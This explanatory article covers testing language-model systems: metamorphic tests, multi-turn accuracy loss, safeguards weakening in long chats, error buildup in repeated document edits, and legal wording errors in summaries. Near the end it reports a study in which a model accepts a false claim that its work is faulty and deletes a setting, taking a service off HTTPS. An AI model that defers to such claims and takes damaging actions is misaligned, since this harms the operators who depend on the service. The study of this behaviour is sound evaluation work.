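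*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes underspecification, a problem in which the data and the test score do not determine which of many possible models the training will produce. The researchers trained several copies of a model on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost identical test scores, but their scores differed much more on inputs unlike the test set, such as distorted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data.

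To tell the copies apart, the team needs to test for the specific behaviour it wants and rerun those tests whenever it retrains the model, even if the main score stays the same.

Separately developed chatbots can also perform similarly until the wording of the questions changes. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on well-formed questions about recent news. When the questions contained deliberate errors, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so users' ordinary mistakes would probably lower scores less.

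### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing lets testers try many wordings without storing a correct answer for each one, because it checks a relation between two or more outputs. The computer scientist T. Y. Chen introduced it in 1998 for programs whose correct output is hard to know. A program that computes sines, for example, should give the same result for x and for 180° − x. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct value of either.

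The method became popular for language models largely through CheckList, a testing tool introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Its invariance tests change an input in a way that should not affect the output, and its directional tests make a change that should move the output in a known way. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment-analysis model had already tested it extensively, but still found new bugs with CheckList. In a separate trial, practitioners who used the tool found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not.

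To apply the method, an engineer at the retailer could take one refund question and write three more versions that should lead to the same decision. The bot would answer all four in separate conversations. A grader would reduce each reply to "refund" or "no refund", and a simple program would compare the decisions.

| Customer's message | Bot's decision |
|---|---|
| Can I get a refund on a jumper I bought 20 days ago? | Refund |
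| bought a jumper 20 days ago can i get my money back | Refund |
| I bought a jumper 20 days ago. Is it too late for a refund? | No refund |
| refund for jumpr bougt 20 days ago?? | Refund |

The test fails because the decisions differ, even though the program doesn't contain the refund policy. The engineer should repeat each message a few times to check that the wording, and not chance, caused the difference. Then someone has to find out which decision is right. Under the retailer's new 14-day window, the third answer is correct, even though it is in the minority. But the bot still uses the old document, and the words "too late" may have pushed it towards a refusal.

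If the bot had promised a refund all four times, it would have passed the consistency test with four wrong answers. Lunardi and colleagues found that more consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters, but more accurate among larger ones.

A directional test can catch some errors that paraphrases miss. If the engineer changes 20 days to 200 in a request, the bot should never switch from refusing a refund to granting one. But a bot that consistently applies the old 30-day window would also pass, so the team still needs some tests whose expected answers come from the current policy.

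Metamorphic tests also raise false alarms, because a paraphrase may change the meaning. In "Can I send back a jumper I got 20 days ago?", "got" could refer to a gift or to the delivery date, and a different policy might apply. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) reports the results of about 561,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 kinds of relation. On average, 18% of the tests failed. The researchers examined 937 failures by hand and judged about 60% to be real faults. The method caught 11% of the faults that testing against labelled answers had missed, so it is more useful as an addition to ordinary tests than as a replacement.

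Rewordings that a language model writes also tend to be tidier than what customers type, so messages from real conversations make better starting points.

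## What goes wrong over several turns of conversation?

A turn is one message from the user together with the system's reply. Most of the retailer's 300 tests have a single turn, but customers often need several. A customer might ask whether she can return a jumper, then add that it was a present, and then that she has worn it once. By her third message, the bot's input is the whole conversation so far, including its own two replies. If its first reply implied that she had bought the jumper herself, that is now part of the input too.

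Testing her three messages separately would not reproduce this, because "I've worn it once" means nothing on its own. Playing back a fixed script doesn't work well either, because the bot words its replies differently from run to run, and the customer's next scripted message may not answer what the bot has just asked.

The number of possible conversations also grows with every turn, until no team can test them all. Suppose a customer's message can be one of five kinds, and the bot's reply can take the conversation in one of two directions. That makes 10 possibilities for one turn, 1,000 for three and a million for six.

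### The Lost in Conversation experiment

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce measured how much worse models do when they receive a task in pieces. They split 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards", each containing one piece of information. One instruction is a school maths problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The table shows its five shards and the best answer a model could give after each.

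| Turn | What the user reveals | Best answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants to know how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight | None |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | None |
| 3 | He makes 20 snowballs an hour | None |
| 4 | He needs 60 | 3 hours |
| 5 | 2 melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers at turn 4 has to abandon its answer at turn 5.

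A small model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It had all the shards and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. If the assistant asked how many snowballs Jay needed, the simulated user could tell it. GPT-4o-mini also detected whether each reply contained an answer and extracted it for scoring. The conversation ended when the assistant got the answer right or the shards ran out. Laban and colleagues read several hundred of the conversations and found that GPT-4o-mini's mistakes had disadvantaged the assistant in fewer than 2% of them.

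Splitting an instruction also rewords it, and rewording alone can lower a score. To control for this, the researchers gave models all the shards in a single message, as a bulleted list. Scores on these lists averaged 95.1% of the scores on the original instructions, so most of the loss in conversations must come from spreading the information over several turns. For the smallest models, the figure was 86% to 92%.

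The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, running each instruction ten times in each form, which made more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task when it received one piece per turn. These are the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the experiment:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn | Share of original score lost |
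|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 25% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 51% |
| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 34% |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 23% |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 48% |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 50% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 39% drop, is the average of the last column across all 15 models. For GPT-4.1 alone, the drop is 38%. The introduction instead describes a fall from about 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points, or 28% of the starting score. The 39% is larger partly because low-scoring tasks count as much as the others. GPT-4.1, for example, lost only 13 points on summaries, but that was half its score.

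The 90% is roughly what strong models score on the four tasks with right and wrong answers. In the results table, the average score across all models and all six tasks falls from about 67 to 40. The 35% figure appears only in a caption in the 2025 preprint, and the conference version by Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) changes it to 39%.

The scoring was lenient in conversations because it counted the assistant's best answer from any turn. The assistant had up to five attempts at the snowball problem, compared with one when it received the whole problem at once. A customer who hears two wrong refund deadlines before the right one may judge the assistant more harshly than this scoring did.

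### Aptitude and unreliability

The researchers ran each instruction ten times so they could separate two kinds of decline. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, roughly how well it does on a good run. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between a good run and a bad one. They calculate both for each instruction, then average each measure across instructions.

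Suppose a right answer to the snowball problem scores 100 and a wrong one scores 0. A model that solves it in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude and an unreliability of 100. A model that never solves it has 0 for both.

When models received the instructions one piece per turn, their aptitude fell by 16% on average, while their unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's score on a good run fell from 82 to 71, but its score on a bad run fell from 68 to 24. With complete instructions, the more capable models were also more reliable, but in conversations the gap between good and bad runs was about 50 points for strong and weak models alike.

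Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when it received complete instructions in a single message. In conversations, unreliability stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user also ran at temperature zero. If two runs differ by one word in an early reply, that can change what the user writes next, and the runs then differ even more.

### How an early mistake survives

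Laban and colleagues found that models tend to give a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions. They then revise that answer instead of starting again, so later answers become bloated. They also give too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in between. Long replies make these problems worse because they contain more assumptions, which the model can later mistake for the user's requirements. The two reasoning models in the experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were about a third longer.

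The problem appears in as few as two turns. The researchers split 31 of the more complex instructions into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o. Its unreliability was 19 points with the complete instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight.

Translation was an exception. Scores didn't fall when models received a document two sentences at a time, because they could translate each pair more or less separately. But in the snowball problem, the last piece of information changes the whole answer. So a support bot that answers five unrelated questions is at less risk than one that collects five facts for a single refund decision. Laban and colleagues argue that most earlier multi-turn benchmarks resemble the unrelated questions, and so make models look better than they are.

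Reminding the model of what the user has said helps only partly. On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, GPT-4o scored as follows:

| What GPT-4o received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The original instruction | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message restating everything | 76.6 |

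The final restatement contains the same facts as the single message, but the score is 14 points lower. The only important difference is the conversation before it. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose chat has gone wrong to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, and to paste that summary into a new chat.

### Results for newer models

Laban's team later repeated the tests on GPT-5 and other recent models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, a February 2026 news report, the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be slightly smaller than these averages suggest, because the report describes a comparison with all the pieces in one message, and the original drop measured that way would have been about 36%.

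In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same six kinds of task on five models and found smaller gaps. Average scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small model Qwen3-14B. The newest models lost the least, but GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original experiment, so part of the apparent progress comes from differences between the experiments. Grok 4.5 scored highest when it got complete instructions in one message, but it didn't have the smallest gap, so a team can't choose the best model for conversations from single-message scores.

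The retailer's bot also looks up documents before it answers, which adds another place for a conversation to go wrong. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models with seven document search methods in 1.5 million simulated conversations. The questions required facts from several documents, and the score measured how closely an answer's words matched the correct ones. Spreading a question over several turns lowered the score by 11.7% on average and by up to 21%. As in the original experiment, aptitude (the score on good runs) fell only slightly, by 1.9 points, while unreliability rose by 47%.

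Some of that loss came from the search. A simple keyword search lost 11.7 points from the rewording alone, though searching again at each turn recovered 5.2 of them. But even when the search found every document the model needed, answers given over several turns scored 11.6 points lower than answers to the complete question. A team that checks only whether its bot retrieves the right policy would miss this loss.

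Models also have trouble revising their own work. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran (2026) scored models on conversations, using a specific, human-written pass-or-fail question for each one. The best model in March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, passed 65.67%. The hardest skill was editing earlier versions of an answer, where the best score was 57.5%. The same weakness could affect a model that edits one document many times.

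### Misread intent and passive users

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the idea that the models are simply unreliable. They argue that guessing early is sensible for a model whose training rewards helpful answers over endless questions. In their view, the conversation fails because the simulated user never objects to a wrong guess and just supplies the next fact, so the model treats the lack of objection as agreement.

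They divide the task into working out what the user wants and then doing it. If I is a possible intention, C the conversation so far and R a response, then:

P(R | C) = sum over all I of P(R | I) × P(I | C)

P(R | I) is the probability that the model gives response R when it knows the user's intention I, and single-message tests show that models are good at this. P(I | C) is the probability the model assigns to that intention after reading the conversation C. Liu and colleagues argue that the conversation leaves the intention uncertain, so the model falls back on what an average user would want. They also argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can solve the problem.

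Their remedy is a mediator, a model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request before the assistant sees it. Another model first writes guidelines for the mediator by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions behind them, using five examples per task. One guideline is to assume that a user isn't satisfied with a solution until they explicitly approve it. The researchers tested the mediator on the four tasks with right and wrong answers.

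| Model | Complete instruction | One piece per turn | With mediator | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% | 62% |

The mediator recovered more than half of the loss for every model. A memory tool that stored and retrieved facts from the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%. Forgetting facts therefore can't be the main problem, and the model must be failing to combine them correctly.

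Liu and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the conversation lacks the necessary information. By the last turn, the simulated user has normally revealed everything, and models do well when they receive the same pieces in one message. Even after a final restatement made the user's intention clear, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it received the list in a new conversation. The earlier exchange itself must therefore cause some of the drop. The mediator both clarifies the request and removes the assistant's earlier replies from the input, so its success fits both explanations.

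*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* tested the effect of those replies by taking finished conversations, replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and asking for the final answer again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. The average score across all tasks rose by 2.7 points, a small part of the gap in scores between complete instructions and conversations.

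Removing earlier replies raised scores by 22 points when the model had to call other software, but lowered them by 13 points when it had to write code, probably because earlier drafts of code are useful. Some of the failures that this fixed might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, but in a check on 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, removing the replies helped more than just trying again.

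A single misreading can ruin a conversation. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and an assistant that records the opposite. Every flight it suggests after that will be wrong. A rejection from the traveller shows that the assistant has made a mistake, but not which of its earlier conclusions to change.

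Their method estimates how likely each conclusion is to be wrong. It deletes conclusions that are very likely wrong and asks the user about those that are only doubtful. In simulated conversations that had already failed once, it needed 46% to 79% fewer extra exchanges than the best alternative to reach the right answer. The result supports Liu and colleagues' emphasis on misread intent, but also shows why an objection from the user may not be enough to correct the model.

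Training can also close much of the gap. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to respond to a task given in pieces as they would to the same task given in one message. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This is evidence that better training can solve the problem, at least for users who reveal information in the way the training data did.

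Both explanations are therefore partly right, because models misread what users want and their own earlier replies then make the misreading harder to correct. None of these experiments shows how large the effect is with real customers. Real customers may object to a wrong answer, which the simulated user rarely does. But they may also change their minds or never mention an important fact, which is why Laban and colleagues believe their simulation underestimates the problem. The retailer could run the same test conversations with one simulated customer who accepts the bot's assumptions and another who challenges them, to see which failures happen only when the customer is passive.

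### Safety in long conversations

Safeguards can weaken over a conversation as well. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards many messages later. It would pass a test that contained only the first message. OpenAI did not report how often its safeguards failed in this way.

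Two months later, OpenAI announced an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. OpenAI also said the new model was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The company built its mental health tests around cases that its models were not yet handling well, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains, so the other 5% is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

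A conversation is harder to handle when no single message looks dangerous. An ordinary request can take on a different meaning if the user showed signs of distress or an intention to hurt someone 20 messages earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training for such cases. In tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

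The warning signs may also be in an earlier chat. OpenAI therefore had a model write short "safety summaries" of serious risks, which ChatGPT can consult in later conversations for a limited time. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes, which could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later chat.

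All four percentages are improvements, and the post gives no absolute failure rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30% of cases, or from 60% to 90%. The model would still fail 70% of the tests in the first case, but only 10% in the second.

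## How do small errors build up over repeated steps?

A mistake can outlast the conversation that produced it. Suppose the retailer also uses a language model to maintain the policy document its bot answers from. Every week someone gives the document to the model in a new chat and asks for a change, such as adding a delivery option or reordering the sections. If an edit in March removes the exception for gifts by mistake, every later edit starts from a document without it, and the bot gives customers the wrong answer about gifts until somebody notices.

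### The arithmetic of compounding

If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a run of 20 steps is flawless 82% of the time, and a run of 100 steps only 37% of the time. A bound in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) implies that when errors are rare, the chance of a flawless run depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors. A 0.1% error rate over 1,000 steps gives one expected error, the same as a 1% rate over 100 steps, so the chance of a flawless run is again about 37%.

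By the same formula, a model with accuracy p per step can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tiny gains in accuracy can matter a great deal. A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, while one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of finishing 693. A test of single steps would show a difference of only 0.9 percentage points between them.

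This simple model assumes that accuracy stays constant and that nobody corrects a mistake. Real machine-learning models can do better or worse than it predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave small open models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

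This happened partly because the models' own mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers put more wrong totals in the conversation history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on repetitive tasks, where accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then collapsed faster than pⁿ would predict.

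In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the simple model is usually too pessimistic about long texts. They estimate that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while grammar and the surrounding words largely determine the rest. If only nine tokens in a 100-token text each carried a 1% risk of a serious error, the text would have a 91% chance of avoiding one, compared with 37% if all 100 did. The paper combines other people's findings and doesn't fit its formula to new data, but it identifies what a team needs to know, which is how many steps in a task can ruin it.

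### DELEGATE-52

The largest test of compounding errors in documents is DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft Research released in April 2026. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, describe 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and weaving. (Laban also led the Lost in Conversation experiment.)

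Each edit comes with a second instruction that reverses it. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts. This round trip is a kind of metamorphic test, because it doesn't require a correct answer for the intermediate version, only a way to compare the final document with the original.

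Every model made ten round trips, or 20 edits, with each set of documents. Each edit started in a new session, so the model saw the current document but none of the earlier conversation. The documents were mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unnecessary material, as it might from an imperfect search.

The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it sharply. The researchers also deleted parts of documents to check that every program deducted at least a proportionate number of points.

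All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 edits, documents edited by the three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost about 25% of their content on average. The average loss across all the models was about 50%. The last column below shows the score each model would have reached if every round trip had preserved the same share of the remaining content as the first.

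| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 | Simple prediction for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | under 0.1 |

Python code was the exception. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly, scoring at least 98 after 20 edits. In every other field, most models scored below 98, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that score in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose, and better on local changes than on edits that reorganized a whole document. Laban and colleagues note that developers can train models on code and similar material by checking the results automatically, which may explain part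 of the difference. A model that reliably edits a company's software may therefore do worse when editing its returns policy.

### Why the loss is slower than predicted

All 19 models ended with scores above the simple prediction. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% of the document's score in the first round trip, but in the tenth it lost only 0.8% of the remaining score.

One reason for the slower decline in the main experiment is that most documents had fewer than ten different edits, so later round trips reused earlier ones. An edit that strips out a file's comments can do so only once. In a separate run on a smaller set of documents, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 after repeating a single edit ten times, compared with 66.9 after a rotation of different edits. Real work usually involves varied edits, so the main experiment may somewhat understate how quickly errors build up.

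GPT-5.4's losses shrank before any edit was repeated, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. Every document had at least four different edits, and the losses in the first four round trips were 5.7%, 5.3%, 4.4% and 4.0%.

The mix of documents probably accounts for much of the rest. Suppose a model preserves half of its documents perfectly and keeps only 88.6% of the others in each round trip. The average after one round trip is 94.3%, the same as GPT-5.4's. After ten, the easy documents are still intact and the hard ones are down to about 30%, so the average is 65%, compared with 56% if every document kept 94.3% each time. The average falls more slowly with each round trip, even though the hard documents deteriorate at a constant rate.

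The individual runs fit this explanation. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least ten points in one round trip a critical failure. In 13.9% of runs, GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip. If every later round trip had carried the same risk, independent of the others, only 22% of runs would have avoided a critical failure. About 45% did, so some documents were evidently much safer than others.

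Critical failures caused at least 80% of the total loss for every model. A smooth average is therefore misleading about a single document, which may come through several edits almost unchanged and then lose a fifth of its content in one. This partly contradicts Kaur's description of "subtle, accumulating errors", because the damage does accumulate but most of it happens in a few large steps.

Those large failures can still go unnoticed. Weak models mostly deleted material, which makes a file visibly shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, deletion explained only 22% to 27% of the loss, and the rest came from content that was present but wrong. Checking the file's length or counting its entries would miss most of those errors.

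### How a short test misleads

After two edits, GPT-5 scored 91.5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1. After 20 edits, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1. A team that compared them after only two edits would have slightly preferred GPT-5, even though it did far more damage over 20. Gemini 3 Flash was more than six points behind Mistral Large 3 after two edits but slightly ahead after 20.

Short tests also make conditions such as document length and unnecessary material look unimportant. Each extra 1,000 tokens in a document lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. Removing the unnecessary material raised its score by 0.4 points after two edits and 6.3 after 20. For GPT-4.1, removing this material seemed to do slight harm at first and helped only later.

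Running the full 20 edits solves this problem only if the team can recognize the damage. Laban and colleagues compared their specialized scoring programs with general-purpose alternatives, including measures of shared text and similar meaning, and GPT-5.4 acting as a grader. The GPT-5.4 grader was the best alternative, but it explained less than 25% of the variance in the specialized scores on about 4,600 reconstructed documents that were close to the original in length. It explained about 40% on the full sample because that sample included empty and truncated files, which any method can mark down.

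The grader's typical mistake was to give a high score to a document that looked like the original but contained errors that changed its meaning. These comparisons treat the specialized programs as correct, so faults in those programs would make the alternatives look worse than they are. But a retailer that asks a model whether two versions of its policy are equivalent should expect the model to miss some errors.

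### Objections and later results

Round trips are a way to measure errors, since users rarely ask for an edit and then ask for it to be undone. The resulting scores can be too high or too low. A model that carries out only part of an instruction has less to reverse, and a grader judged about one edit in six to be only partly done, so some scores may be too high. Laban and colleagues also assume that errors made during an edit and its reversal rarely cancel out. That seems reasonable for random errors but less so for systematic ones. If a model converts the accounts into euros at the wrong exchange rate and converts them back at the same rate, it gets a perfect score even though the euro amounts were wrong.

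Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test that does not measure task success or user satisfaction. The follow-up adds that commercial products can reduce the loss with repeated checks and specialized tools, but it doesn't measure by how much.

The most contested finding is that tools didn't help. The researchers gave four models a basic harness, software that let them use tools to read files, write files and run Python. All four did worse with it than when they wrote out the new document directly, by about six points on average after 20 edits. In a May 2026 Hacker News discussion, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading a file and writing it all back is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Coding assistants usually have a command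 that replaces one passage and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

This objection is strong for small edits, because a model can't corrupt a paragraph it never rewrites. It is weaker for edits such as splitting and merging accounts, which touch almost everything. The models also could have used Python to make targeted replacements. Other developers on Hacker News doubted that replacement commands improve accuracy much, and one reported that comments disappeared when a coding assistant moved code between files. Commenters also pointed out that the experiment had no human comparison, so it doesn't show whether a tired office worker would do better.

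Later benchmarks suggest that the problem isn't limited to one crude harness. *DocOps* (July 2026) found that agents often lost track of the whole document while making edits that looked right locally. For example, an agent could edit the pages of a PDF and leave outdated or misplaced pages in the final file. Agents also damaged formulas, styles and bookmarks while completing the requested change.

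DELEGATE-52 tested models from March 2026 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced. Scores for OpenAI's models had already risen from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 in 16 months. Newer models still struggle with the related task of extending the same program over many stages. On a leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra met the strictest standard at about 16% of stages and the "core" standard at about 69%. Opus 5.5 met them at about 14% and 74%. Building on a Python file repeatedly is evidently much harder than preserving it through reversible edits.

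### When errors cancel or get repaired

Numerical errors can partly cancel out. If each of 100 steps randomly rounds a total up or down by a penny, the final error is typically about 10p. If every step rounds down by a penny, the error is £1. A missing gift exception has no opposite error to cancel it, so it stays missing unless someone or something restores it.

Correcting errors between steps makes a long process much more likely to succeed. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of error, and a check finds and corrects 90% of the errors before the next step begins. The rate of uncorrected errors falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps with no uncorrected errors rises from 37% to 90%.

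Some checks are already part of ordinary tools. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes how a harness validates a request to edit a file and returns an error if the request is faulty. The model then usually tries again. This check can catch a request in the wrong format, but not a well-formed edit that mistakenly changes "14 days" to "40 days".

Checking the content itself can also have a large effect. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) tested a loop in which a model wrote clinical notes and revised any that failed a set of automatic checks. Over 250 patient visits, the share of notes that passed rose from 26.8% to 83.2% for a small model and from 74.8% to 98.4% for a leading one. Because the loop keeps revising a note until it passes, a higher pass rate shows that more notes satisfy the checks, not necessarily that they are accurate. Teams need to measure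 accuracy separately, ideally by having people compare some of the notes with what happened in the visit.

A check that raises false alarms can cause new damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how 14 models responded to false claims that their work was faulty. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged the reasons not to remove a setting and then deleted it anyway, which took a service off HTTPS, the encrypted protocol for web traffic. Thirteen of the models gave less weight to the evidence when the claim was about work they had just completed.

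Suppose the check in the earlier example also rejects 5% of correct steps, and the model introduces errors into one in five of those while trying to fix them. This adds errors to about 1% of steps and lowers the chance of a flawless 100-step run to 33%, slightly worse than with no check. A team should therefore measure false alarms as well as missed errors before it lets a model act on the check's results.

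Checkpoints limit the damage from errors that get through. After each edit, the retailer can save the new version and run code that checks facts the edit should not have changed, such as the refund deadline, the list of exceptions and the number of sections. If a check fails, the retailer goes back to the last good version and loses one edit instead of several months of edits. The code should rerun every check after a repair, because fixing one part can break another. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) describes this risk in shared workspaces, where improving one project's plan can remove something that another project needs.

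For a small edit, a line-by-line comparison with the old version will show any unintended changes. A major reorganization alters nearly every line, so the retailer has to rely more on the tests of specific facts.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss unrequested changes that build up over many edits. If the retailer accepts any edit that alters less than 2% of the text outside the requested change, ten edits could each pass and together alter about 18%. The retailer should compare each draft with the last version that a person read and approved, updated with any deliberate changes staff have made since.

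## Why do summarizers change the meaning of legal text?

A line-by-line comparison can show what an edit changed by mistake, but it helps little with a summary, which changes nearly every line on purpose. Contracts and policies are especially risky to summarize because a few short words determine who has to do what. A summarizer can swap or drop those words and still produce a sentence that reads well.

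A company may be held liable if its summarizer changes the meaning of a legal text. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of an Air Canada passenger whom the airline's chatbot misled about its bereavement fares. In 2024 a tribunal found that this was negligent misrepresentation by the airline.

### The small words that carry legal effect

"Shall" and "must" impose a duty. "Should" usually makes only a recommendation, and "may" usually gives permission. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025), a study of how language models interpret such words, draws much the same distinctions.

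Conditions and exceptions determine when a duty applies, and time limits depend on when they start as well as how long they last. "Within 14 days of delivery" gives a customer a later deadline than "within 14 days of purchase".

"And" and "or" matter just as much. If a shop accepts returns that are "unworn and in the original packaging", a worn jumper in its box doesn't qualify, but it would if "and" were changed to "or". Word order can also change what a phrase applies to. In "gift cards and sale items bought online are non-refundable", it is unclear whether "bought online" applies to the gift cards too. If a summarizer changes this to "sale items bought online and gift cards", the phrase applies only to the sale items, which may not be what the shop meant.

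Words that are synonyms in everyday use can have different legal meanings. Beauchemin and colleagues give an example from Quebec law, where an automobile moves by mechanical force but a vehicle may also move by human force. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile, so swapping the words in an insurance policy could change what it covers. The researchers define legal meaning as how well a text "conveys the legal details and exceptions and does not misrepresent the law."

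### Three changed words

Suppose a contract contains this clause:

"The supplier shall notify the customer within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to cause harm."

A summarizer turns it into this:

"The supplier should notify the customer within 72 hours if the breach is likely to cause harm."

Fourteen of the 17 words are unchanged, but "should" turns a duty into advice. The rewrite also covers fewer breaches, because it applies only to those likely to cause harm, rather than to all except those unlikely to cause it. Suppose the supplier loses a laptop and can't establish whether anyone could read the files. Harm is neither likely nor unlikely, so the supplier must notify the customer under the original but not under the rewrite.

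The mistake is easy to make because "unless" and "unlikely" form a double negative, and removing double negatives is normally good advice for plain writing.

### How automatic checks score the rewrite

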